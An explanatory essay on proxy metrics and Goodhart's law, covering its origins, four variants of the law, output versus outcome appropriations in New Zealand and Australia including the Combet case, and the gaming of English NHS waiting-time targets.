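# Proxy metrics and intended outcomes in measuring the performance of AI systems

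## Outputs, outcomes and why a measure can fail as a target

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of another that is harder to measure. Schools, for example, use exam marks to measure how well they have educated their pupils. Developers and buyers of AI systems similarly count the tests that a model's code passes when they want working software, or the customer queries that an automated agent closes when they want customers' problems solved.

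A proxy metric may track the intended result well enough when little depends on the number. It tends to track the result less well once it becomes a target, meaning that someone attaches a required value and a consequence to it. The consequence may be money, a rank, a decision to release a product, or the reward used to train an AI model. People, or the training process, then search for whatever raises the number. The harder they search (the more optimisation pressure they apply), the more chances there are for the number and the result to diverge. Writers have called this Goodhart's law since the 1970s. A common fix is to set the target on the result itself.

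### From inputs to outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes divide the work into a chain of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. When a county clears snow from its roads, the inputs are ploughs, salt, fuel and drivers' wages, and the activity is ploughing. The output, a countable product of the activity, is miles of road cleared. The outcome is the change the county was paying for: people get to work, and fewer of them crash on the way. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for development organisations, uses the same chain but adds "impact" at the end for the ultimate change. It also warns that agencies use these words inconsistently, so it is worth checking what each agency means by "outcome" before comparing them.

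Outputs are attractive measures because counting them is quick and takes little effort, and because nobody disputes whose work they were. The snow depot can total the miles its crews cleared by evening, using logs the drivers already keep. Crash figures arrive months later, and a mild winter will improve them even if the crews do nothing differently. The OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results* states that an organisation has full control over its inputs, activities and outputs, but only partial control over outcomes.

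It is hard to work out how much of an observed outcome a programme caused, a problem known as attribution. *Managing for Results*, a 1997 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at federal programmes that were learning to measure their results. It found that their greatest challenge in analysing and reporting was to separate a programme's own effect from the effect of everything else, even though the agencies had volunteered as pilots or had already begun to measure performance. A later GAO guide adds that a proper evaluation usually takes in more information than an agency can feasibly monitor all the time.

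Administrators also have a self-interested reason to favor output counts, which are easy to control. The psychologist Donald Campbell pointed out in *Reforms as experiments* (1969) that a published failure is politically damaging, and that most administrators therefore prefer evaluations whose results they can control.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The law's name comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target monetary aggregates (measures of how much money an economy holds) to try to control inflation. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, recounts this history in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country chose the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property bust would have weakened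 them anyway, but the breakdowns looked worst in the aggregates that the authorities had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Goodhart meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation, without a theory. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the revised paper in 1976 and identifies it as the first reference to the law. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 central-bank paper, gives somewhat firmer evidence. It summarises a comparison of developed economies in which the targeted aggregate in each country behaved differently from the untargeted ones.

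Campbell's version came from the evaluation of social programmes. He published it in December 1976 in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which a journal reprinted as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these two laws, the first about corruption of the indicator and the second about the corruption that follows in the process it measures.

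Campbell's example from policing shows how pressure to improve a measure can corrupt both the measure and the process it monitors. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could inflate the rate by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only once they had solved the case. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, at the expense of justice. A burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and the sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell relied on believed that many of those confessions were false. Campbell took this evidence seriously but conceded that most of it was anecdotal.

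The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

These three statements make different claims. Goodhart's is about a correlation and does not explain why the correlation fails. Campbell's is about people under pressure, is a matter of degree, and includes harm to the work itself, which Goodhart's does not cover. Strathern's leaves out both the statistics and the words "tend to", so read literally it means that every measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, which is too strong. Campbell thought that the American census and cost-of-living index were relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to study why. The defensible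 form of Goodhart's law is the weaker one, that a statistical regularity tends to fail once somebody uses it for control.

### Four ways for the relationship to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which a measure can fail as a target. They imagine a regulator, meaning whoever sets the target, who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold.

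In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise that happened to raise it. For example, the snow depot with the best figures in January probably had both a good crew and an easy month.

The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the measure and the intended outcome. For example, a wind gauge that reads low above its design limit will track storm damage well except in the strongest storms, which do the most damage.

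Causal failure occurs when the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the outcome. For example, if an engineer chooses sites for windmills using past wind readings and builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind and the readings no longer describe it. This can happen even if the engineer understands the physics perfectly.

The adversarial variant occurs only when a second party has its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

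Only this last mechanism can involve cheating. The other three can operate even when everyone in an organisation is honest and wants the right outcome, so a divergence between metric and outcome does not prove bad faith. Even the adversarial variant does not require anyone to break a rule. The cobra breeders delivered dead cobras, as the offer required. This was gaming, because they raised the metric by actions that did not serve the outcome. Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have announced a target often want to show success, and may not object when they notice somebody manipulating the figure.

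The distinctions are useful in practice because the remedies differ. An auditor may catch the false confessions, but auditing can't remove luck from a test score.

### How much of a lead is real

The regressional variant is the simplest of the four, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the one where a few lines of algebra show how far the outcome falls short of the metric.

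Suppose that a system's score is its true value plus an error. Both terms follow normal distributions, the error averages zero, and the two are independent. The best guess at the true value is then a straight line in the score, with a slope equal to the covariance of value and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of the value, that covariance is just var(value). The variance of the score is var(value) + var(error). Hence:

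expected true value, given the score = mean + (score − mean) × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

When value and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. If a system scores 20 points above the mean, the best estimate is that it is 10 points better than average and the other 10 points are luck. If value and error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the system has about an 8% chance of being no better than average.

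The ranking is still useful under these assumptions because a higher score means a higher expected value. A buyer with no other information should therefore choose the top scorer, but expect its value to fall short of its score. The shortfall grows with the top scorer's lead, so it is largest when someone picks the single best of many candidates.

Averaging four independent runs cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the fraction of score variance due to real differences from 0.5 to 0.8. A 20-point lead then implies an expected true lead of 16 points. But more runs do not reduce distortion, the degree to which the actions that raise a metric differ from those that raise the outcome, and a metric with very little noise can still be highly distorted.

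Some of what Goodhart saw in 1975 may have been regression to the mean. Each central bank had chosen the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record so far, and the best record is usually partly due to luck. The chosen aggregates could therefore be expected to become somewhat less steady even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour in response to the target.

### What the word "proxy" leaves open

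In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that calling a metric a proxy does not show that using it is a mistake. A proxy leaves things out by definition, but it lets people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. We still need an explanation of when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which many features of the world matter, the proxy covers only some of them, and resources are finite. Maximising the proxy then reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, lowering it would free resources for something the proxy does count, which would raise the score.

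That alone does not amount to harm. In Neth's example, we care about the sum of two goods, x and y, and the budget limits 2^x + 2^y to 20. The proxy counts only x. Maximising it leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss for someone who began at 3 and 3, with a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who began at 2 and 2, with a total of 4, even though they give up all of y.

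The damage from maximising a proxy depends on the starting point. Neth's condition, called Actual Balance, holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and any attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. For example, a university department that counts publications may gain by letting the significance of each paper slip slightly, but if significance disappears, no number of papers makes up for the loss.

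The condition strikes me as the right sort of thing to look for, though the result has limits that Neth admits.

It concerns the long run and doesn't specify when the harm begins. It also assumes that a single optimiser causes every change, with no rivals or outside events such as bad weather. His most practical remedy is to keep optimising a proxy until outcomes get worse and then stop. This runs into the attribution problem again, because somebody has to notice the decline and know that the proxy caused it.

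### Moving the target to the outcome

When what an organisation counts differs from what it wants, the obvious remedy is an outcome-based target, one set on a measured outcome instead of an output. Monetary policy changed in this way. The monetary targets of the 1970s were a means of controlling inflation. Goodhart's *Monetary Regimes* (2016) describes how New Zealand, between 1984 and 1990, became the first country to make inflation itself its central bank's target. A bank with such a target still has to rely on forecasts, because its actions take effect only after a delay. It needs to estimate inflation one to two years ahead, and *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, a note from the university forecasting centre CLU CERF, reports that accurate forecasts have proved difficult.

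Inflation is also a metric, and someone has to choose the index used to measure it. Goodhart argues that no single index is perfect, and he asks whether policy was sound in the years before 2008, when consumer prices rose slowly and house prices rose fast. Stable prices did not bring the financial stability that central bankers had generally assumed would follow.

Campbell describes an employment office where managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, which led the staff to hold quick, ineffective interviews. Rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs was much closer to measuring the office's purpose, but it led them to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglect those who most needed help. Campbell gives no figures, so the second target may still have been better. Evaluating a change from an output target to an outcome target requires checking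 whether it removed the gap between the metric and the intended result, shrank it, or moved it to something the new metric doesn't measure.

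## Government budgets: New Zealand funds outputs, Australia funds outcomes

From 1989, New Zealand's Parliament funded departments for the outputs they produced and left outcomes to ministers, even as the country was making an outcome, inflation, its central bank's target. Ten years later, Australia chose to fund its departments for outcomes.

Both parliaments chose between outputs and outcomes in the wording of their appropriations. An appropriation is the legal authority to spend public money, up to a maximum sum and only for a stated purpose. It is a weaker instrument than a target, because a department receives the money before anybody knows the results and does not have to return it if they are poor. American job-training programmes went further by tying pay to measured outcomes. But the stated purpose of an appropriation still determines what a department has to answer for and whether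 anyone can hold it accountable.

### Paying for outputs in New Zealand

New Zealand's budget controlled inputs such as salaries and equipment until the Labour government of 1984–90 changed it to fund outputs. Under the Public Finance Act 1989, Parliament appropriated money for classes of output, such as policy advice or the custody of prisoners, and ministers in effect bought those outputs from departments. The State Sector Act 1988 had already made department heads chief executives on fixed-term contracts. They could now choose their own staff and equipment, and in return were accountable for delivering the outputs.

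Ministers answered for the outcomes. The reformers cared about outcomes, and the Centre for Public Impact, which studies government, lists focusing spending on the government's desired outcomes among the aims of the 1989 Act. But the reformers divided responsibility according to who controlled what. A chief executive can make sure that a prison service runs 500 training courses, but can't make sure that fewer prisoners reoffend, because that also depends on the courts and the job market. The minister decided that the courses were worth buying, so the minister should explain why reoffending has not fallen.

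Funding outputs avoids the attribution problem. But a chief executive can deliver everything in the agreement while the outcome gets no better, and has no contractual reason to point this out.

In 1995 the Treasury and the State Services Commission, which oversaw the public service, asked the American public-policy professor Allen Schick to review the system. In *The Spirit of Reform*, Schick (1996) credited the reforms with making departments more efficient and their managers more accountable. He also criticised a habit of managing by checklist, in which managers worked through the items in their agreements and were liable to treat anything unlisted as somebody else's business. As in the model Neth uses, whatever the agreement left out could decline while the score improved.

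*Getting Better* (2000) went further and rejected the distinction between outputs and outcomes itself. It argued that the reformers had reduced a complex reality to "essentially artificial dualities" such as this one, and had neglected the less quantifiable things that sustained a strong public service culture.

New Zealand then loosened its focus on outputs without abandoning it. After a centre-left coalition took office in 1999, officials gave more weight to outcomes and to cooperation between departments, and Parliament amended the Public Finance Act in 2004 to support this. Scott (2008) wrote in *After the Reforms* that one of the public sector's challenges was still to make managing for outcomes routine, rather than something only unusually talented teams did. Further amendments in 2013 let ministers group several categories of spending into one appropriation with a single overall purpose,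 and move money between those categories without going back to Parliament.

### Appropriating for outcomes in Australia

Australia adopted outcome appropriations in its budget for 1999–2000. The finance minister explained in a February 1999 letter to the president of the Senate that the annual bills would appropriate money "on the basis of outcomes" instead of for inputs or programmes. Departments would report their plans and results under the same outcomes, so that members of parliament could follow the money from the bill to the annual report.

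The letter also made an exception, which later became important, for the costs of running departments. Australian budgets separate these departmental expenses, which include salaries and supplies, from administered expenses, which are sums such as grants, subsidies and benefits that a department passes on under rules set by the government. Parliament would tie each administered sum to a particular outcome. Departmental money would remain a single amount for each agency, and the bill would divide it among the outcomes "for information purposes only", so that the agency could respond to changing priorities.

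The Appropriation Act (No. 1) 2005–2006, for example, listed the running costs of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under the heading "Departmental Outputs". Despite the heading, Australia's Parliament was not buying specified outputs, as New Zealand's Parliament was.

| Outcome stated in the Act | Departmental (A$ million) | Administered (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient and effective labour market assistance | 1,235.2 | 1,970.4 |
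| Higher productivity, higher pay workplaces | 140.1 | 90.6 |
| Increased workforce participation | 72.2 | 560.6 |
| Total | 1,447.6 | 2,621.6 |

None of these outcomes has a number, a date or a baseline. They describe the direction of a desired change, and a department could claim to be pursuing any of them by very different means.

### Combet v Commonwealth

In May 2005 Australia's prime minister, John Howard, announced a plan to change employment law. The trade unions began a campaign against it, and in July the government replied with newspaper and radio advertisements promising more jobs, higher wages and a stronger economy. By mid-August it had signed advertising contracts worth at least A$3.84 million but had not yet introduced a bill. The money came from the department's running costs, and the government justified the spending under the second outcome, "Higher productivity, higher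 pay workplaces".

Greg Combet, the secretary of the national union federation, and Nicola Roxon, an opposition member of parliament, asked the courts to declare the spending unauthorised. They argued that the advertisements fell outside the stated outcome, so Parliament had not appropriated money for them. The High Court of Australia rejected their case by five votes to two in *Combet v Commonwealth of Australia* (2005).

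Four of the five judges in the majority, Gummow, Hayne, Callinan and Heydon, held that the outcome was irrelevant. Section 8 of the Act allowed a department to spend administered money only on activities meant to contribute to the outcome listed beside it. Section 7 required only that departmental money be spent on "the departmental expenditure of the entity", and did not mention outcomes. A note to the Act's definitions described the amounts shown against each outcome as "notional" and said they did not restrict the scope of the spending. The advertisements therefore did not have to relate to productivity or pay, as long as they were departmental expenditure, which the plaintiffs had not disputed. The four judges saw nothing novel in this, because Parliament had long voted lump sums for running departments and since the mid-1980s had limited them chiefly by amount.

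Chief Justice Gleeson reached the same result for different reasons. He thought the outcomes helped to define departmental expenditure and could exclude spending clearly unrelated to a department's business. But Parliament had chosen very general words, and a court had to apply them as generally as they were written. The court could ask only whether someone might rationally regard the advertisements as being in pursuit of the outcome, because whether they would in fact raise productivity was a political or scientific question. Both sides accepted that drafting legislation and advising ministers served "higher productivity, higher pay workplaces", whatever the merits of the advice. Gleeson found it hard to see why persuading the public to accept the legislation did not serve that outcome too.

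Justice McHugh dissented on both points. If outcomes did not limit departmental spending, he wrote, they were "but pious aspirations" that a department could disregard. He read the note as applying to the amounts, not the outcomes, so a department could move money between outcomes but could not spend it outside all of them. The finance minister had promised a clear link between the bills and the annual reports, and departments had to itemise their running costs by outcome in those reports. That made little sense if the money could be spent outside the outcomes. McHugh also noted that the government's lawyers had accepted in argument that the spending had to fall within one of the outcomes, although the four judges thought the government had left the other argument open.

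He then looked for a rational connection between the advertisements and the outcome, and found none. Nothing in them told workers how to produce more or encouraged employers to pay more, and the government had offered no expert evidence that reassuring people about a reform raises productivity. Justice Kirby also dissented. Ziegert's *Does the Public Purse have Strings Attached?* describes the minority as reading the Act in light of Parliament's constitutional role in overseeing what the executive spends.

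Gleeson and McHugh agreed that outcomes mattered and that the test was a rational connection between the spending and the outcome, but they reached opposite conclusions because they differed on how many steps could separate the two. Gleeson accepted a chain in which advertising wins public support, support helps the law to pass, and the law raises productivity. Almost any activity of an employment department could pass that version of the test. McHugh's version makes the outcome a stricter limit on spending, but judges would have to solve the attribution problem without data and often before the results exist.

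### Tighter wording after Combet

The decision weakened parliamentary control over a large share of the budget. Departmental items made up about A$33.8 billion of the A$47.4 billion in the Act, or 71%, and under the four judges' reasoning the outcomes did not restrict how any of that money was spent. Lindell (2007), in *The Combet case and the appropriation of taxpayers' funds for political advertising*, asked whether the case had eroded fundamental principles. Laing (2007), in *Accounting and Accountability*, used the case as the starting point for a wider account of the obstacles to parliamentary scrutiny of spending that had built up over the previous decade.

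The Labor government that took office in late 2007 asked Andrew Murray, a senator from a minor party, to review the transparency of the budget. In his 2008 review, Murray criticised outcome statements as too broad and recommended more detail on the programmes beneath them. The government then had departments rewrite their statements to name the intended result, the people it was for and the activities meant to achieve it. From the 2009–10 budget, departments also set out their programmes under each outcome in the explanatory documents that accompany the budget bills.

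This addressed Gleeson's point, since a narrower outcome excludes more spending. But the other four judges would have reached the same result however precise the outcome had been, because the obstacle for departmental money was in the legal structure of the Act.

The High Court returned to *Combet* in *Wilkie v Commonwealth* (2017), when it upheld the funding of a postal survey on same-sex marriage. Twomey (2017) objected that the ruling lets the executive allocate and spend money under a standing authorisation without parliamentary scrutiny.

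### Why agencies count outputs

American experience from the same period helps explain why few governments had tried to budget by outcome, and why the outcomes they wrote tended to be vague. The US Congressional Budget Office published Philip Joyce's *Using Performance Measures in the Federal Budget Process* (1993) as Congress was about to require federal agencies to measure their performance. Joyce gave several reasons why agencies measured outputs more readily than outcomes.

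A private firm can judge itself by profit, but a public agency first has to establish what it is for, and the people it answers to may disagree. A bus company that values efficiency runs only the routes that pay for themselves, while one that values access serves as many people as possible, whatever the cost. The same figures could count as success under one aim and failure under the other. Joyce added that legislators sometimes leave a programme's purpose unclear so that enough of them will vote for it. An outcome may therefore be vague because the law would not have passed otherwise, and advice on drafting will not fix that.

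Agreeing on a purpose does not solve the attribution problem. Joyce noted that managers who expect to be punished for bad figures have a reason to collect only good ones.

GAO had surveyed 102 federal agencies, and most reported that their measures were based on results. Case studies by GAO and the Congressional Budget Office found that such measures were much less common than the survey suggested. Joyce's office visited six agencies or programmes that experts regarded as among the best at measuring performance, and outcome measures were rare even there. None of the six used performance measures to decide how much money a programme received. Joyce doubted that such measures could ever determine funding on their own, because poor results might mean that a programme is badly run, which would argue for cutting its budget, or that it has too little money, which would argue for increasing it.

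His own examples show how easily outputs and outcomes can be confused. He listed the rate at which police clear cases as an outcome measure, in contrast to outputs such as arrests. Officers inflated this same clearance rate in Campbell's account, and classifying it as an outcome did not make it harder to corrupt.

*Shifting from Output to Outcome Measurement in Public Administration* (Rajala, Laihonen and Vakkuri, 2018) collects arguments for governments to keep measuring outputs. Many match Joyce's. Others are that measuring outcomes properly can take up front-line staff's time, and that outputs sometimes reflect outcomes well enough. For instance, if people choose to use a public park, the council can already learn something about its value from the number of visits. The paper presents these arguments as holding in some settings but not others, and does not test them.

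### How the public judges the two kinds of figure

Politicians also have to defend budgets to voters, who may respond better to outputs than to outcomes. Van Ryzin, Grosso and Charbonneau tested this in *Evidence of an Output Bias in the Judgment of Public Performance*, using descriptions of two real American programmes, one to prevent HIV infection and one to keep pupils with disabilities in high school.

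The first study, in February 2018, included 840 American adults recruited online. For each programme, each person saw either an output or an outcome, chosen at random, along with the programme's total cost and the cost per unit.

| Programme | Total cost | Output shown | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV prevention | $551,478 | 104 people served, at $5,303 each | 11 infections prevented, at $50,134 each |
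| High-school support | $350,200 | 206 pupils served, at $1,700 each | 34 extra graduates, at $10,300 each |

Half of the respondents also learned the dollar value of each outcome. Lifetime treatment for a person with AIDS cost over $250,000, and each high-school graduate brought society about $90,000 in benefits. On those figures, the HIV programme returned about five times its cost and the school programme nearly nine times. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each programme was effective, efficient and a good investment of tax dollars.

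People who saw only the number of pupils served rated the school programme more highly than people who saw the number of extra graduates (p < 0.01), even though a programme can serve many pupils without helping any of them. The HIV results leaned the same way, but the difference was statistically significant only for the question about tax dollars, not on the combined scale (p = 0.11). The effects were also small. In the school experiment, everything the researchers varied explained about 1% of the variation in ratings.

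One explanation is that people read an output as if it were an outcome, so 104 people served sounds like 104 infections prevented. Another is that a program's cost per outcome is higher than its cost per output. Van Ryzin and his co-authors illustrate this with a flu campaign that vaccinates 1,000 people for $20,000. If a tenth of them would have caught flu and the vaccine works half the time, the campaign prevents 50 cases. The campaign therefore costs $20 per vaccination but $400 per case prevented, and the more honest figure makes it look twenty times as expensive.

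A second study, with 1,105 adults in July 2019, gives some support to the price explanation. The researchers removed the unit costs from the school description and strengthened the wording to say that a "rigorous evaluation" showed the programme had "caused" the 34 graduations. This time people who saw the outcome rated the programme more highly than people who saw the output. Because the researchers changed the price information and the wording together, either change, or both, could explain the result. The printed description also gives a total cost of $305,200 in the outcome-only versions and $350,200 in the others. That may be a misprint, but if respondents saw those figures, the outcome-only versions had a small advantage.

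People who saw both figures gave the lowest ratings. They may have taken 34 out of 206 for the graduation rate, when 34 was the number of additional graduates. Van Ryzin and colleagues tested members of the public, not officials, and used only brief descriptions of unfamiliar programmes. Even so, a minister who publishes outcomes in full may get less credit for a programme that works than one who publishes only the number of people served.

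### The case for each choice

The argument for funding outputs is that they are enforceable. An auditor can check whether the 500 prison courses took place, and the chief executive cannot blame the economy if they did not. But the courses may be the wrong ones, and a department that is responsible only for delivering them may keep running them for years.

Funding outcomes puts the purpose of the spending on record. Members of parliament can ask whether the spending serves that purpose, and a department can drop a method that fails without waiting for a new appropriation. *Combet* shows that a stated outcome may do little to restrain a government in court. Gleeson replied that Parliament is also a check, since it can demand more detail before it votes for a vague outcome and can examine the spending afterwards. That depends on members having the information and the will to use it. However,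 the case is poor evidence against outcome-based targets in general, because Australia never attached a measured value to the disputed outcome, or any consequence for missing it.

The two systems have since moved closer together. New Zealand still authorises most departmental spending by category of output, but ministers must now explain what each appropriation is meant to achieve and how they will assess it. Australia still appropriates by outcome, with programmes and performance measures in the supporting documents. Its appropriation Acts tie administered money to outcomes but describe the division of departmental money between outcomes as notional. A department that spends departmental money on something outside all of its outcomes may have to justify that to a Senate committee. On the majority's reasoning in *Combet*, however, it has not exceeded its appropriation if the money went on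 departmental expenditure.

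## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

Unlike Australia's outcome statements, the targets set for England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s were numerical and carried penalties. Ministers limited how long patients could wait, and managers whose organisations broke the limits risked losing their jobs. Each patient dealt with inside the limit is an output. Patients dislike waiting, so that output has some value in itself, but the intended outcome is their health, which the limits did not measure. Investigators documented a good deal of gaming, but there is also good evidence that one of the targets saved lives.

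### Stars and sanctions

From 2001 each NHS trust, a body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other local services, received an annual rating of zero to three stars. The last ratings came out in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target, divided into a small group of "key targets" and a longer list of other indicators. Managers of trusts with bad figures faced public shaming and possible dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also assessed their health services, but did not publish star ratings or tie sanctions to the results.

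From 1996, ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

Accident and emergency (A&E) departments in England had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer. By the spring of 2004 this had fallen to 5.3%, although more people were coming. The share of patients that departments had to deal with in time rose to 98% that December, and the government lowered it to 95% in 2010.

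England also set limits on waits for planned hospital treatment, where it had a poor record. A lecture published by the Office of Health Economics (2016) gives an average wait for a hip replacement of 244 days in 2000, among the longest in an international comparison. Ministers cut the maximum wait from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

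### The spike at eight minutes

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of gaming. In the clearest case, the health inspectorate found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

The corrections were visible in the distribution of response times. Beyond the most common times, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly with each extra minute, because distances and traffic do not change at the eight-minute mark. At some trusts, the number jumped at eight minutes. Bevan and Hood took this as a strong sign that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as taking less than eight. A surplus of cases just before a threshold and a shortage just after it together suggest that somebody moved cases from one side to the other.

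A spike shows that people responded to the threshold, but not how. Staff may have falsified the times or rounded them, although rounding should also produce smaller spikes at other round numbers. They may have worked faster as the limit approached, which was the purpose of the target. They may also have let quick cases run close to the limit, in which case the spike includes patients who waited longer than necessary. False entries are the most likely explanation for ambulances, because a crew can do little to shorten a nine-minute journey once it has set off, whereas an emergency department can still do a lot to speed up care for a patient who has been there for three hours and forty minutes.

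Telling these explanations apart requires a second record that the trust does not control, such as the survey of emergency department patients. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients waiting no more than four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. Memory is imprecise, but a 19-point gap is too large to ignore. However, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement.

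### Meeting the target with an honest clock

Staff could also game the targets without falsifying any times. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the building until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new calls. Another target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of admission, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds. Ambulance trusts could decide which calls to class as life-threatening, and the proportion they classed this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where the eight-minute target was easier to meet.

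The worst harm Bevan and Hood report occurred at a large hospital's eye clinic. The hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an undercount.

Bevan and Hood then set out two conditions for government by targets to work. The measured part of a service must represent the whole well enough that what the targets omit matters little. The damage from gaming must also be limited, either because most providers are honest and remain so once targets are introduced, or because the measures cover so much of what matters that gaming them can do little harm.

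They doubted that the English regime met these conditions. They thought there was too little evidence to tell whether most trusts were honest, but the studies they cited found gaming at between 7% and 33% of organisations, and the ratings seemed to be increasing that share. The measures also left out most of clinical quality, so a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service.

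Much of the data came from the same trusts that were being rated, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood therefore concluded that reported performance had improved dramatically, but that it was impossible to know how much of the improvement was genuine. They recommended keeping targets but adding independent audits of the data, inspection visits, and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when, much as drivers do not know which speed cameras are switched on.

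### England compared with Scotland

At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on the list in England had been waiting more than 12 months for planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Figures from a single date cannot show what caused the difference, because England might already have been ahead.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. They measured how the shares of people on the list who had waited more than six, nine and 12 months changed in England after 2001, then subtracted the changes in Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but no such regime. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share waiting over six months fell from 30% to 20% in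 England and rose from 25% to 27% in Scotland. The estimated effect of the regime would be −10 − 2 = −12 percentage points.

Subtracting Scotland's change removes the effect of anything that influenced waits equally in both countries, such as a new surgical technique. The method works only if waits in England would otherwise have followed the Scottish trend. If England had also hired more surgeons than Scotland in those years, the estimated effect of the targets would include the effect of the extra surgeons. Propper and colleagues found that waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference depended on which data they used.

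The design is weaker here than it would be in most settings because it compares recorded waits, and only English managers' jobs depended on those records. False entries would therefore look like a real effect. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 English trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Deliberate misreporting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, though it may explain some of it.

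The eye clinic raises a different worry, that hospitals cut waits by neglecting other aspects of care. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) looked for this by using both the comparison with Scotland and data on individual English hospitals. It found shorter waits and no apparent decline in other aspects of care. This finding is consistent with the eye clinic case, because an average across hospitals can hide serious harm at one of them.

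### Estimating deaths from the spike at four hours

The four-hour target came into force across England at once, and there were no systematic records of emergency waits from before, so researchers could not compare English hospitals before and after the target, or hospitals with and without it. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead used the spike to estimate the target's effect. A revised version, published in an economics journal (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), had the same headline results.

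The data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to official death records. The star ratings had ended by then, but hospitals were still fined for missing the target. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the 95% target in any week owed about $300 for each patient who stayed over four hours, while it was paid an average of $140 for treating an emergency patient. Many departments had software that changed the colour of a patient's name on the screen as the deadline approached.

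The economists first estimated how long patients would have stayed without the four-hour target. They counted departures in ten-minute intervals and fitted a smooth curve to the counts below 180 minutes and above 400, where they assumed that the target had no effect. They then extended the curve across the gap. The real counts were well above the curve just before 240 minutes and below it afterwards. They had set the upper limit at 400 so that the surplus and the shortfall were equal. By comparing the real counts with the curve, they estimated that the target shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for patients between the two limits, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

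The second step was to look at deaths within 30 days. Comparing death rates on either side of the threshold would mislead, because the patients whom staff hurried through were not typical of those who would have left earlier anyway. Moving them changes the death rate of the group before the threshold, even if speed does nothing for their health. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that this change in the mix of patients would produce on its own:

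expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left before four hours anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients moved forward)

Here ρ, taken from the first step, is the share of patients leaving between three and four hours who would have left by then anyway. The two death rates come from a smooth curve fitted to deaths by length of stay. Any difference between the observed rate and this expected rate is the estimated effect of the target on health.

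The observed death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a 14% reduction. That implies a fall from about 2.9% to 2.5%, or four fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients who left in the hour before the deadline. The relative reduction shrank to about 3% after a year.

One of the two most important assumptions is that staff did not make room for patients near the deadline by neglecting those who would leave within three hours. Gruber and colleagues checked whether new arrivals waited longer when the department had many patients close to the four-hour deadline. Those likely to need more than three hours did wait longer, but there was no such jump for those likely to leave sooner.

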